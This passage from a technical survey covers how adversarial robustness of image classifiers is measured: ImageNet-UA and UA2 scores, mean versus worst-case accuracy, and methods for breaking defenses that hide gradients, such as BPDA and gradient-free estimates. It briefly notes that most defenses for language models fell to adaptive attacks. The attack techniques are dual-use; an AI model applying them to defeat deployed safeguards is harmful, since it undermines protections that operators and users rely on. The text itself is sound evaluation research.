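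For snow, the six ATA values are 84.0, 81.1, 77.7, 65.6, 59.5 and 41.2, which add up to 409.1. Suppose a model that never trained on snow has accuracies of 80, 70, 60, 30, 15 and 5, which add up to 260. Its score is 100 × 260/409.1, or about 64. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean of the scores for six attacks: snow, fog, JPEG, Gabor (a visual noise pattern), elastic (which warps the image) and ℓ1 (which limits the sum of pixel changes).

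According to OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a score near 100 means the model does about as well as one built with advance knowledge of the attack. Even a model trained on the attack usually scores below 100, because ATA uses the best model for each attack strength separately. Among ℓ∞-trained models, the highest score against the ℓ∞ attack was 89.1.

The division also makes it harder to judge risk from the score. A UAR of 50 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 37% under fog but 30% under JPEG. At the highest JPEG strength, ATA is 1.1%, so failing on every image there barely lowers a model's score.

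### The trade-off between trained and unseen attacks

Kang and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 of ImageNet's classes with ℓ∞ limits from 1 to 32 pixel levels, then scored them on the attack they had trained against and on the six unseen ones:

| ℓ∞ limit in training | Clean accuracy | Score on ℓ∞ | Score on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
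| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Both scores improve up to a limit of 4. Raising the limit from 4 to 32 lifts the ℓ∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowers the unseen score from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would choose the network trained at 16 and not notice that it did worse, on average, against other attacks than the one trained at 4. All the adversarially trained networks still did much better on unseen attacks than the normal one.

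Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks fit ℓ∞ changes too closely when the limits are large. Part of the decline may instead come from lower accuracy on clean images. Between limits of 4 and 16, clean accuracy and the unseen score both fell by about 11% of their value. But between 16 and 32, clean accuracy fell by 5% and the unseen score by 15%, so lost clean accuracy is unlikely to explain that drop.

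Training with an ℓ2 limit worked better. The best ℓ2-trained network scored 50.7 on the unseen attacks, and one with a clean accuracy of only 68.3% scored 50.5. Combining ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training took twice the compute and raised the best score to just 50.9. The ℓ1 attack is similar to ℓ2, which may have helped the ℓ2-trained networks' scores, but ℓ2 training also substantially improved scores on all the other unseen attacks except fog.

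### The 2023 score

The newer score, UA2 (short for "unforeseen adversarial accuracy"), drops the division and the six strengths. It is the plain mean of a model's accuracies under eight attacks at medium strength:

$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

The best model that Kaufmann and colleagues tested was a large DINOv2, a vision model pretrained without labels. Its UA2 was 27.7%, the mean of its accuracies under eight attacks. It scored 14.3% under JPEG, 42.6% under elastic, 39.7% under wood, 17.7% under glitch (which shifts the colors in horizontal bands), 46.2% under kaleidoscope (which overlays colored polygons), 17.2% under pixel (which makes the image blocky), 14.2% under snow and 29.9% under Gabor.

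UA2 needs eight attack runs instead of 36 and is an ordinary accuracy score. It can't be compared with the 2019 scores, which were measured on 100 classes instead of 1,000 and used attacks that had to make the model predict a specific wrong label, chosen at random.

The table shows UA2 for eight models, together with accuracy under an ℓ∞ PGD attack limited to 4/255. The last two columns, worked out from the published accuracies, show how much depends on the way the eight results are combined:

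| Model | Clean | ℓ∞ | UA2 | UA2 without kaleidoscope | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 14.2% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞-trained | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 28.3% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞-trained | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 25.2% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| Swin-base | 85.3% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
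| ResNet-50, ℓ2-trained | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 15.8% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 11.3% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

DINOv2 ranks first because of the kaleidoscope attack, where it leads the adversarially trained ViT-base by 38 points. Without that attack, it drops to third. Anyone using the benchmark to choose a model should therefore look at the accuracy on each attack and give more weight to attacks similar to those they expect.

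### High scores without ℓ∞ robustness

ConvNeXt-V2-large and Swin-base had no adversarial training, and the ℓ∞ attack reduces both to zero accuracy. They still beat both adversarially trained ResNet-50s on the unseen attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that ℓ∞ robustness isn't necessary for robustness to unseen attacks, and that a decade of general progress in computer vision has produced some robustness to unseen attacks.

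Adversarial training helped a great deal against unseen attacks when the architecture was held fixed. It raised UA2 from 1.6% to as much as 13.9% for ResNet-50, and from 9.7% to 22.3% for ConvNeXt-base. The winning models' results don't contradict this, because those models have newer architectures than ResNet-50, and some had much more pretraining. However, *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), which tested models on 18 attacks from the suite, includes a case in which adversarial training with small pixel changes made a ResNet-50 more vulnerable to the other attacks.

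DINOv2's high score is also open to doubt. Its accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD fell only from 16.7% at a limit of 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, while the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 dropped from 46.8% to 23.9%. Making the limit four times as large should let an attack do far more damage. When Kaufmann and colleagues switched to stronger attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy fell to 0.0% at every limit. The eight attacks behind UA2 also search with PGD, so a better search might lower the 27.7% score considerably. ConvNeXt-V2-large and Swin-base don't show the same warning sign, because plain PGD already reduces their ℓ∞ accuracy to zero.

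### Choosing the strength of the attacks

OpenAI warns that testing too narrow a range of attack strengths can reverse a test's conclusions. Kang and colleagues describe a network trained against ℓ2 changes that seems to resist the elastic attack well when the warping is slight. With stronger warping, its accuracy falls far below what its ℓ2 results would lead one to expect. Someone who tested only slight warping would have wrongly concluded that robustness carries over from one attack to the other.

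The strengths of different attacks have no common unit, since a limit of 15 on snow has nothing to do with a limit of 0.05 on wood grain. Kang and colleagues therefore calibrated each attack by its effect on models trained to resist it:

1. Find the largest strength at which such a model is still within about 3 points of normal accuracy on clean images. This is the bottom of the range.
2. Find the smallest strength at which its accuracy falls below 25%, or at which the images confuse people. This is the top.
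3. Compute ATA at the bottom strength and at each doubling up to the top.
4. Keep the six strengths whose ATA values are closest to those of the ℓ∞ attack.

For Gabor noise, the ten candidates ranged from 6.25 to 3,200, and the procedure selected 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. The procedure requires training many models for every new attack, but other testers can reuse the published values.

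UA2 has low-, medium- and high-strength versions, and Kaufmann and colleagues mostly report the medium one. A developer with a particular use in mind should report all three, because the ranking of two models can change with attack strength. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026), a study of hidden marks that are supposed to survive editing, points out that the same nominal setting degrades images by different amounts depending on the software and the picture's content, so it is worth measuring how much the attacked images changed as well as stating the limit.

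### Mean or worst attack

Mean accuracy across attacks is the right summary if attackers choose their methods without regard to the model. An attacker who has a copy of the model can try every attack on every image and keep whichever works. Suppose one attack fools a model on half of the test images and a second attack fools it on the other half. The mean accuracy is 50%, but the model's accuracy against someone who tries both attacks on each image is zero.

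Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, report both figures for CIFAR-10 networks. They used the eight UA2 attacks and four others, among them the attack each network had trained against. These are the results for two adversarially trained networks, and for a third whose training also penalized changes in output when random noise was added to the image:

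| Training | Clean | Attack used in training | Mean of 12 attacks | Worst single attack | Worst attack for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.1% | 70.0% | 44.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| ℓ∞ | 85.5% | 51.0% | 48.7% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| ℓ∞ with noise penalty | 78.0% | 40.6% | 51.6% | 26.6% | 8.4% |

The ℓ∞-trained network's mean accuracy across the whole collection is nearly as high as its accuracy on its own training attack. But when an attacker picks the best attack for each image, its accuracy falls to 1.3%, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. The noise penalty adds only three points to the mean and lowers accuracy on clean images and on the training attack, but no single attack gets the third network below 26.6%. Its accuracy in the last column is lower, at 8.4%, because the attacks fool it on different images.

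Average and worst-case scores can also rank models differently. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Like the 2019 ImageNet-UA score, their score compares a model's accuracy under an attack with that of a model trained on the same attack. The best average score was 67.76 out of 100, but the best worst-case score was 3.30, which means that at least one attack left even that model with 3.3% or less of the accuracy that training on the attack would have achieved. Every model did worse than random guessing in its worst case. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average and had the lowest clean accuracies of the 16.

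Changes that improve a model's average score across attacks may not improve its worst case. In further experiments for *MultiRobustBench*, a million synthetic training images raised the average score but left the worst case about the same. Longer training raised the average and lowered the worst case, because the networks became weaker against the elastic attack.

For a security decision, accuracy under the worst attack for each image is usually more relevant than mean accuracy across attacks, but it has drawbacks as a benchmark score. It hardly separates models when they all score close to zero. It also can't rise as testers add attacks, only fall or stay the same, so scores from suites of different sizes aren't comparable. Reporting it alongside the mean and the accuracy under each attack avoids most of these problems.

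### Whether people still recognize the image

An error on an attacked image counts against the model only if the original label is still right. Kaufmann and colleagues checked this by asking four people per image to classify it by multiple choice or mark it as corrupted. The majority was right on 95.4% of clean images and on about 91% of images attacked at medium strength. The Glitch attack was the exception, with 80.2% of its images classified correctly and another 16.0% rated as corrupted or ambiguous.

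A perfect UA2 score is therefore closer to 91% than to 100%, and closer to 80% on glitch. This makes little difference now, because no model in the table above averages more than 28%. It will matter more as models improve, and it already matters at high strength, which the study didn't cover. The study's multiple-choice format also made the task easier than naming an object without help.

Whether people can still recognize an attacked image can depend on the model under attack. OpenAI shows the same strong attack on three networks, and the better defended the network, the more the attack distorts the image. Against an undefended model, the attack causes an error before it has used much of the distortion it is allowed. An attack that leaves images recognizable when aimed at a weak model may make them unrecognizable when aimed at a strong one, so testers should show people images made against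 the model they are evaluating.

### After the suite is published

Once a suite is public, developers can train on its attacks, which are then no longer unseen. Kang and colleagues advise against training on their six attacks for this reason, and say the suite doesn't cover every conceivable attack. Their advice is hard to enforce. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained networks on snow, kaleidoscope and the other UA2 attacks. This was legitimate because they were studying how to update a model after a new attack appears, but a UA2 score for one of those networks would be little evidence of its robustness to unseen attacks.

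A developer who picks the training method with the highest UA2 has fitted the method to the eight attacks, even without training on them. Kaufmann and colleagues partly address this by providing eleven further attacks, including fog and blur, for tuning a defense before the final test. But all nineteen attacks use PGD to adjust hidden variables within a norm limit, so a model on which PGD happens to work badly would do well in both the tuning and the final test.

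How different an attack must be to count as unseen is also open to dispute. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* calls robustness to unseen distortions the property "most often claimed and least often verifiable", and objects that a system trained on one width of blur and tested on another still gets credit for generalizing. It avoids the problem by testing systems trained without any distortion. Doing the same for adversarial robustness would exclude most defenses, so testers have to remove the overlap between training and test attacks instead. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes* left FGSM and PGD out of its test for this reason. The *MultiRobustBench* leaderboard lists the share of its attacks that each model was trained on, which was 8.84% for the model with the best average.

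A public attack can still be useful if the model's developer didn't use it. The score then measures transfer, which is how much of the robustness gained from one set of attacks carries over to another. The 2019 trade-off is a transfer result, and it remains valid even though the six attacks are now public. But transfer to eight known attacks is weak evidence of robustness to a ninth that someone invents to beat the model. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that the space of possible changes is too large to model, so a defense should also include a way to update the model quickly when a new attack appears.

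## Attacking the defense itself, and telling a robust model from a weak attack

An attack built to beat one particular model has an advantage over any public suite of attacks. Developers can prepare by attacking their own defense first, using everything they know about it. If their attack fails, they can't tell from the robust accuracy alone whether the model is robust or the search was too weak to find the adversarial examples that exist.

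Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the difference between the two cases obscurity. Let L(θ) be a model's average loss under the worst allowed change to each input, and $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$ the average loss that attack f manages to cause. Then

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, obscurity is the share of test images that have an adversarial example f fails to find. Nobody can compute L(θ) for a large network, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on obscurity, since every adversarial example it finds is real. PixelDefend, a defense that cleans up images before classifying them, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its original evaluation but less than 10% under Uesato and colleagues' attack, so its obscurity to the original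 attack was at least 65 points.

### Defenses that fell to better attacks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images and got past all of them. One method retrains a digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. It flagged 98.5% of attacks on new test images when the attacker computed them on the original classifier. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the retrained classifier, and it succeeded every time, with an average change to the image only about 10% larger than before.

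Another method adds a separate detector network to an unchanged classifier. Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into one function, which returns "adversarial" if the detector flags the input and the classifier's label otherwise. They attacked this function as they would an ordinary classifier, again with 100% success. Of the ten methods they tested, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

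The next year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a single machine learning conference. These were all the accepted defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, so they weren't chosen for looking weak. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially, within the attack limits each defense's inventors had set. Adversarial training was one of the two defenses that didn't rely on useless gradients. It kept about 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, close to its original score, and Uesato and colleagues didn't get it much lower either.

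*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) offered guidelines to prevent such mistakes. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 2020 re-evaluation still found overestimated robustness in thirteen more defenses, all published after the guidelines. Robustness has also been overestimated in defenses for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the twelve defenses tested. In their original evaluations, most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero.

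### How a defense can hide its gradients

Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded image, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. Adversarial examples still exist, because a change of several levels can push many pixels over a rounding threshold.

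Athalye and colleagues' remedy is to keep the rounding when running the model and ignore it when computing the gradient. If g is the preprocessing step and f the classifier, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

This works when g(x) is similar to x. If it isn't, the attacker can train a smooth approximation of g and compute the gradient through that. Both versions are called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack is much less effective if the attacker also skips g when running the model, and against one of the nine defenses, doing so didn't work at all.

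Some defenses alter each image at random, which makes a single gradient unreliable. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Other defenses pass the image through a network many times, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or become enormous. The attacker can restrict the search to images that this repeated step leaves unchanged, so the step's gradient is no longer needed.

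Uesato and colleagues did without the model's gradients altogether. Their attack moves every pixel value up or down at random, then does the exact opposite, and compares the two outputs. With v the random pattern of +1s and −1s and δ the size of the move, the estimated direction is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{J(x+\delta v) - J(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$$

where J is the quantity that the attacker wants to lower, and the attack averages many such estimates at each step. Because δ isn't tiny, the estimate can detect changes that a true gradient misses, such as those caused by rounding. This attack brought an ImageNet defense that removes noise from images down from 75% accuracy to 0%.

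### Checks that a sound attack passes

Some results can occur only if an attack isn't working properly. The simplest check is to run the attack for more steps. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps until the curve levels off, then doubling the steps to confirm that it stays level. At a limit of 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one defense required a million. Pintor and colleagues describe a defense made of several networks. Its inventors had measured 48% accuracy against ten steps of PGD, but accuracy fell to zero when the attack ran for 100 steps.

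An attack's success rate should also rise with the amount of change allowed. With no limit, it should reach 100%, because the attacker can replace the picture with one of something else. If an unlimited attack fails on some images, its search must have missed changes that would have worked.

The failure of an unlimited attack does not by itself show that a model's robustness figure is wrong, because a search can get stuck far from the original image and still work well close to it. Pintor and colleagues attacked six recent robust models, using ten images for each and setting no limit on how far the attacks could change an image. The attacks failed on at least two of the ten images for every model, and they concluded that the published robustness figures were unreliable. But one of the models came from Rebuffi and colleagues, and a CIFAR-10 model by the same group has since kept 61.9% accuracy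 under two much larger sets of attacks.

An attacker with the model's gradients should do at least as well as one without them, since they can ignore the gradients. For the same reason, PGD should beat a single-step attack. Random sampling shouldn't find adversarial examples that PGD misses, even with 100,000 tries. Carlini and colleagues advise making these comparisons image by image, because an average can hide a group of images on which only the weaker attack succeeds. Gradient-free attacks, however, do badly against randomized models.

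An attack can pass all of these checks and still be too weak. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". But researchers began to treat five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues as a complete test for hidden gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the five signs don't cover every case, so a defense that shows none of them may still hide its gradients.

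### Finding out why an attack failed

Pintor and colleagues automated part of this work with six indicators, each tied to a particular fault and a repair:

1. The gradient is zero or can't be computed. Use BPDA.
2. The loss jumps around when the input barely changes. Average over many nearby inputs.
3. The search found an adversarial example and then moved away from it. Keep the best image found, not the last one.
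4. The loss was still falling when the search stopped. Add steps or change their size.
5. The attack fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself. Include the missing parts of the defense in the attack.
6. Even an unlimited attack fails. Change the loss that the attack optimizes.

The third fault was a bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The last two repairs require someone who understands the defense, and nobody has automated them.

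Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven defenses, with 100 test images each:

| Defense | Main fault in the original attack | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that saturates the output layer | Gradient unusable | 95% | 1% |
| Activation function that makes the loss noisy | Unstable loss | 67% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Unstable loss | 32% | 0% |
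| Several networks combined | Too few steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector based on the classifier's weaknesses | Too few steps, tiny gradients | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Extra class for rejected inputs | Too few steps, search trapped in that class | 75% | 3% |

An adversarially trained model triggered no indicators, and its accuracy stayed at 48%. Researchers already knew that the original evaluations of six of the seven defenses were wrong, so these results mostly show that the indicators can explain a known failure. The results don't show how often the indicators would miss a new kind of failure. Pintor and colleagues add that a more powerful attack may still succeed when no indicator is triggered.

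Running a standard attack without adapting it to the defense can make the defense look more robust than it is. AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, comes with two loss functions. Against the detector in the fifth row, one left 3% accuracy and the other 68%. Against JPEG compression, they left 51% and 70%, because AutoPGD had to attack a copy of the model without the compression.

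### Planting a weakness

A more direct check is to give the attack something to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build a vulnerable version of the defended model for each test image:

1. Pick random points well inside the norm ball around the image, and others on its surface.
2. Run all of them through the defended network up to its last layer.
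3. Replace the last layer with a new one, trained to tell the inner points from the surface points. If it does so perfectly, every surface point is an adversarial example for the original image.
4. Run the original attack on this two-class model, with the same settings, and record whether it finds an error.
5. Try about as many random points as the attack had queries, to see how hard the test is.

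An attack passes if it finds an error for at least 95% of the images and clearly beats random guessing. For defenses with a detector, the planted examples also have to get past the detector. A second test instead requires the attack to find examples that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector tends to fail at least one of the two tests.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to thirteen published defenses, and the original attacks failed it for eleven. Two of those eleven defenses had never been broken. For the first, the original attack found the planted weakness in only 4% of images. The evaluation code had left part of the network in training mode, which changed the model during the attack. With that error fixed and 75 attack steps instead of 20, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The second defense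 was a detector, originally tested with an attack that did not account for it. A tailored attack reduced its accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed. In the first, the attack tried to change the model's predicted label instead of making it wrong, so it sometimes corrected an existing mistake. The planted model makes no mistakes on clean images, which hides this bug. In the second, the test was too easy, with random guessing succeeding on more than 75% of the images. Testers should therefore start with the hardest setting and relax it only until the attack passes.

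An attack can also fail the test and still break a defense, as four of the thirteen improved attacks did, but a high robust accuracy measured with that attack can't be trusted. Passing rules out the possibility that the attack is too weak to find even a planted weakness, but a natural weakness may be harder to find.

### Attack ensembles

Since no single attack is best against every model, testers run several, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks at one fixed limit. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, let the tester choose how much computation to spend, and measure robustness at every limit at once. Their attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error. If attack a finds one of size $d_a(x)$ for image x, the robust accuracy at limit ε is

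$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\min_{a} d_a(x_i) > \varepsilon\right]$$

To build an ensemble, they repeatedly give more queries to whichever attack improves the overall result most per added query. A query here is one forward or backward pass through the model, so a PGD step uses two queries. They chose the ensembles using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

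Scionis and colleagues mostly compare ensembles by how close they come to the best result from their whole collection of attacks. This favors their own ensembles, which are drawn from that collection. Robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual limits is a fairer comparison. With 12,000 queries, their ensemble lowered robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did, on average by 1.5 points for ℓ2 changes and 0.6 points for ℓ1. For ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model under ℓ2 changes, where robust accuracy was 20.3% against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the ensemble.

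The close agreement for ℓ∞ is encouraging for the leading adversarially trained models, because a new search with more computation found almost nothing extra. But both ensembles use versions of AutoPGD, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. All the attacks in the new ensembles also need gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can't fairly test a defense that hides its gradients, so the diagnostic checks have to come first.

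Measuring at every limit matters when choosing between models. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 limit, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. Measuring at every limit can also save queries, because more queries can only lower a model's curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is below an older model's curve after 12,000, the developer can reject the new model without running more queries.

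### A defense that was hard to attack

Sometimes a tailored attack makes only slow progress, and it is hard to tell whether the model is robust or the attack is weak. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes. They tested several compression networks on ImageNet, with perturbation limits from 2/255 to 16/255.

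Hyperprior, one of the compression defenses, was a clear case of hidden gradients. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, its accuracy was 78.8% under white-box PGD, about the same as on clean images, but only 48.8% under an attack that didn't account for the defense. When Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, PGD did no worse. With gradients from a network trained to imitate the compression, accuracy fell to 1%.

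CRDR, another compression network, has an adjustable level of realism. At the high setting it invents plausible detail, such as leaf texture, to replace what the compression removed. It was much harder to break, as the results at a limit of 4/255 show:

| PGD steps | Accuracy, low realism | Accuracy, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
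| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 7.7% | 19.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Higher accuracy on clean images accounts for only part of the advantage. After 400 steps, the high-realism version keeps 31% of its clean accuracy, and the low-realism version keeps 17%.

Räber and colleagues argue that hidden gradients don't explain this. Attacks using CRDR's own gradients did better than those using a stand-in, as expected if the gradients are sound. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, a 400-step attack reduced accuracy to 1.3%. They also found that the loss around an attacked image varied no more at high realism than at low.

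That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because at both settings the loss varied about six times as much as for the undefended classifier. Räber and colleagues accept that both versions may hide their gradients to some degree, and they ran most of their tailored attacks for only ten steps. An adversarially trained network with about the same clean accuracy scored 33.2% under the ten-step attack, slightly less than CRDR. Scionis and colleagues tested what appears to be the same network with AutoAttack and their own ensemble, and it still scored 32% to 33%. CRDR's score, by contrast, fell by almost half with more steps, so 19.2% is best read as the lowest figure anyone has reached so far.

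### Unlimited attackers and the cost of an attack

Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker who keeps trying for as long as it takes. One objection is that real attackers have limited time and attempts. A spammer won't use a week of computing time on one message, and a website may block an account after a few hundred failed uploads. A breakable defense can still be worth having if it makes attacks take much more computing time or many more attempts.

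Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defense works, which is a separate question from how hard it is to break. They accept that security can rest on the amount of computation an attack needs, as it does in cryptography, but they don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. Carlini and colleagues make the more practical point that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps of PGD but not 1,000.

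Both sides can be satisfied if evaluators measure and report the resources an attack requires. A full curve of accuracy against number of queries lets an operator find the model's accuracy against the attackers they expect. The report should list computation on a copy of the model separately from queries to the live system, because only the queries can trigger an alarm. It should also include human effort. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses they studied as attacking them, so a developer who publishes the code makes the next attack much less work. The effort required also changes once an attacker can reuse earlier work, as researchers do when they retrain attackers against improved Go programs.

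Attacking the defense itself can take surprisingly little computing time. Räber and colleagues report that CRDR and its classifier take about 2 seconds to process 100 images on one consumer graphics card. A 400-step attack would therefore need about 8 seconds per image for the forward passes, plus the time for the gradients. A rival defense, which cleans images with a diffusion model, takes more than an hour for 100 images, so the same attack would need at least four hours per image, or more than five months for a test set of 1,000.

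Such a defense is a bigger obstacle for the tester than for an attacker who needs only one image. A tester with limited computing time should attack fewer images thoroughly. With 100 images, one standard deviation of the accuracy estimate is at most 5 percentage points, whereas stopping the attack after ten steps would have overstated CRDR's robust accuracy by 17 points.

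## Training for attacks not yet seen, and retesting with new attackers

Developers usually respond to a successful attack by training the model on it, so that attack is no longer unseen. Some training methods are meant to make models robust to attacks beyond those in the training data. Testing whether they do requires attackers that had no part in the training. Experiments with Go programs show how much difference such attackers can make.

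### Widening the perturbation set

One approach is to train against several kinds of change at once, as Tramèr and Boneh (2019) did with combinations of norm balls. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are two perturbation sets, the worst change in the combined set is the worse of the two separate ones:

$$\max_{\delta \in S_1 \cup S_2} L = \max\left(\max_{\delta \in S_1} L,\; \max_{\delta \in S_2} L\right)$$

The developer can run one attack per perturbation set on each training image and keep the result with the highest loss. Each added set requires another search at every training step, and the model may become more robust only to the sets used in training. On ImageNet-UA, training on two norms at once scored barely higher than training on the better one alone.

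Laidlaw and colleagues (2021) replaced the norm with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares the features a neural network computes for two images. A single limit on this distance can cover small pixel changes, slight warping and recoloring. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way with a limit of 1 was 64.5% accurate under an attack that warps the image and 67.5% under one that recolors it. A smaller network with ordinary ℓ∞ training got at most a few percent right when the attacker could warp the image.

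But perceptual training can fail against perturbations within its own set. The strongest perceptual attack, at half the limit used in training, reduced the same network's accuracy to 9.8%. The search that generated the training examples was evidently too weak, the same problem Mądry and colleagues had when they trained with FGSM. Dai and colleagues also point out that the perceptual set contains a large part of the other attacks in the test. They reserve "unforeseen" for an attacker whose perturbation set includes every perturbation allowed in training and more.

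### A bound on the loss under an unknown attack

Call the perturbation set used in training S and the attacker's larger set T. Dai and colleagues split the difference between what the developer measures and what the attacker can cause into two parts:

$$L_T(f) - \hat{L}_S(f) = \left[L_T(f) - L_S(f)\right] + \left[L_S(f) - \hat{L}_S(f)\right]$$

$L_T$ and $L_S$ are the average worst-case losses over the data distribution, and $\hat{L}_S$ is $L_S$ computed on the training examples. The first bracket is the difference in loss caused by training against the wrong attacker, and no amount of data from the same source removes it. The second is an ordinary sampling gap, which more data narrows.

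To bound the first bracket, they write the model as a feature extractor h followed by a classifier g, and measure how far an attacker can move the features. They call this the variation:

$$V(h,T) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2\right]$$

The argument is short. Take the worst version of an image in S and the worst version in T. Both lie in T, because T contains S, so their features differ by no more than the maximum in the formula. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most σ, and the loss changes by at most ρ per unit of change in the output, then on average

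$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \leq \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The developer can't compute V(h,T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function s exists, an increasing function with $V(h,T) \leq s(V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor h being considered. If it does, reducing the variation over S also lowers the upper bound on the variation over T. For a linear feature extractor and norm balls S and T, where T has twice the radius of S, s doubles its input. If S contains only the unaltered image, as in normal training, the variation over S is zero for every model, so no such function exists in general.

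It is unclear whether neural networks have one. Dai and colleagues measured the variation of 315 saved CIFAR-10 models and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. That is encouraging for the norms they measured, but it proves nothing about attacks that don't resemble them. They also warn that the bound can be loose, as a rough calculation shows. In most of their experiments h is the whole network, so σ is 1, and for the usual cross-entropy loss ρ is $\sqrt{2}$. If an attacker can move the outputs by 2 units, the bound lets the loss rise by about 2.8, which is more than the total loss of a classifier that spreads its confidence evenly over ten classes (2.3).

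### Penalizing variation

The bound is more useful as a guide to training than as a guarantee. Dai and colleagues add the variation over S to the adversarial training objective, with a weight λ:

$$\min_{f = g \circ h} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(f(x'), y_i) + \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x'') \rVert_2\right]$$

PGD estimates the second maximum by moving two copies of the image at once, pushing their features as far apart as it can. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with ℓ∞ training at 8/255 and ℓ2 training at 0.5. In the last three columns the attacker can choose between the training attack and the new ones for each image:

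| Network and training | λ | Clean | Training attack | ℓ∞ at 12/255 | Warping | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
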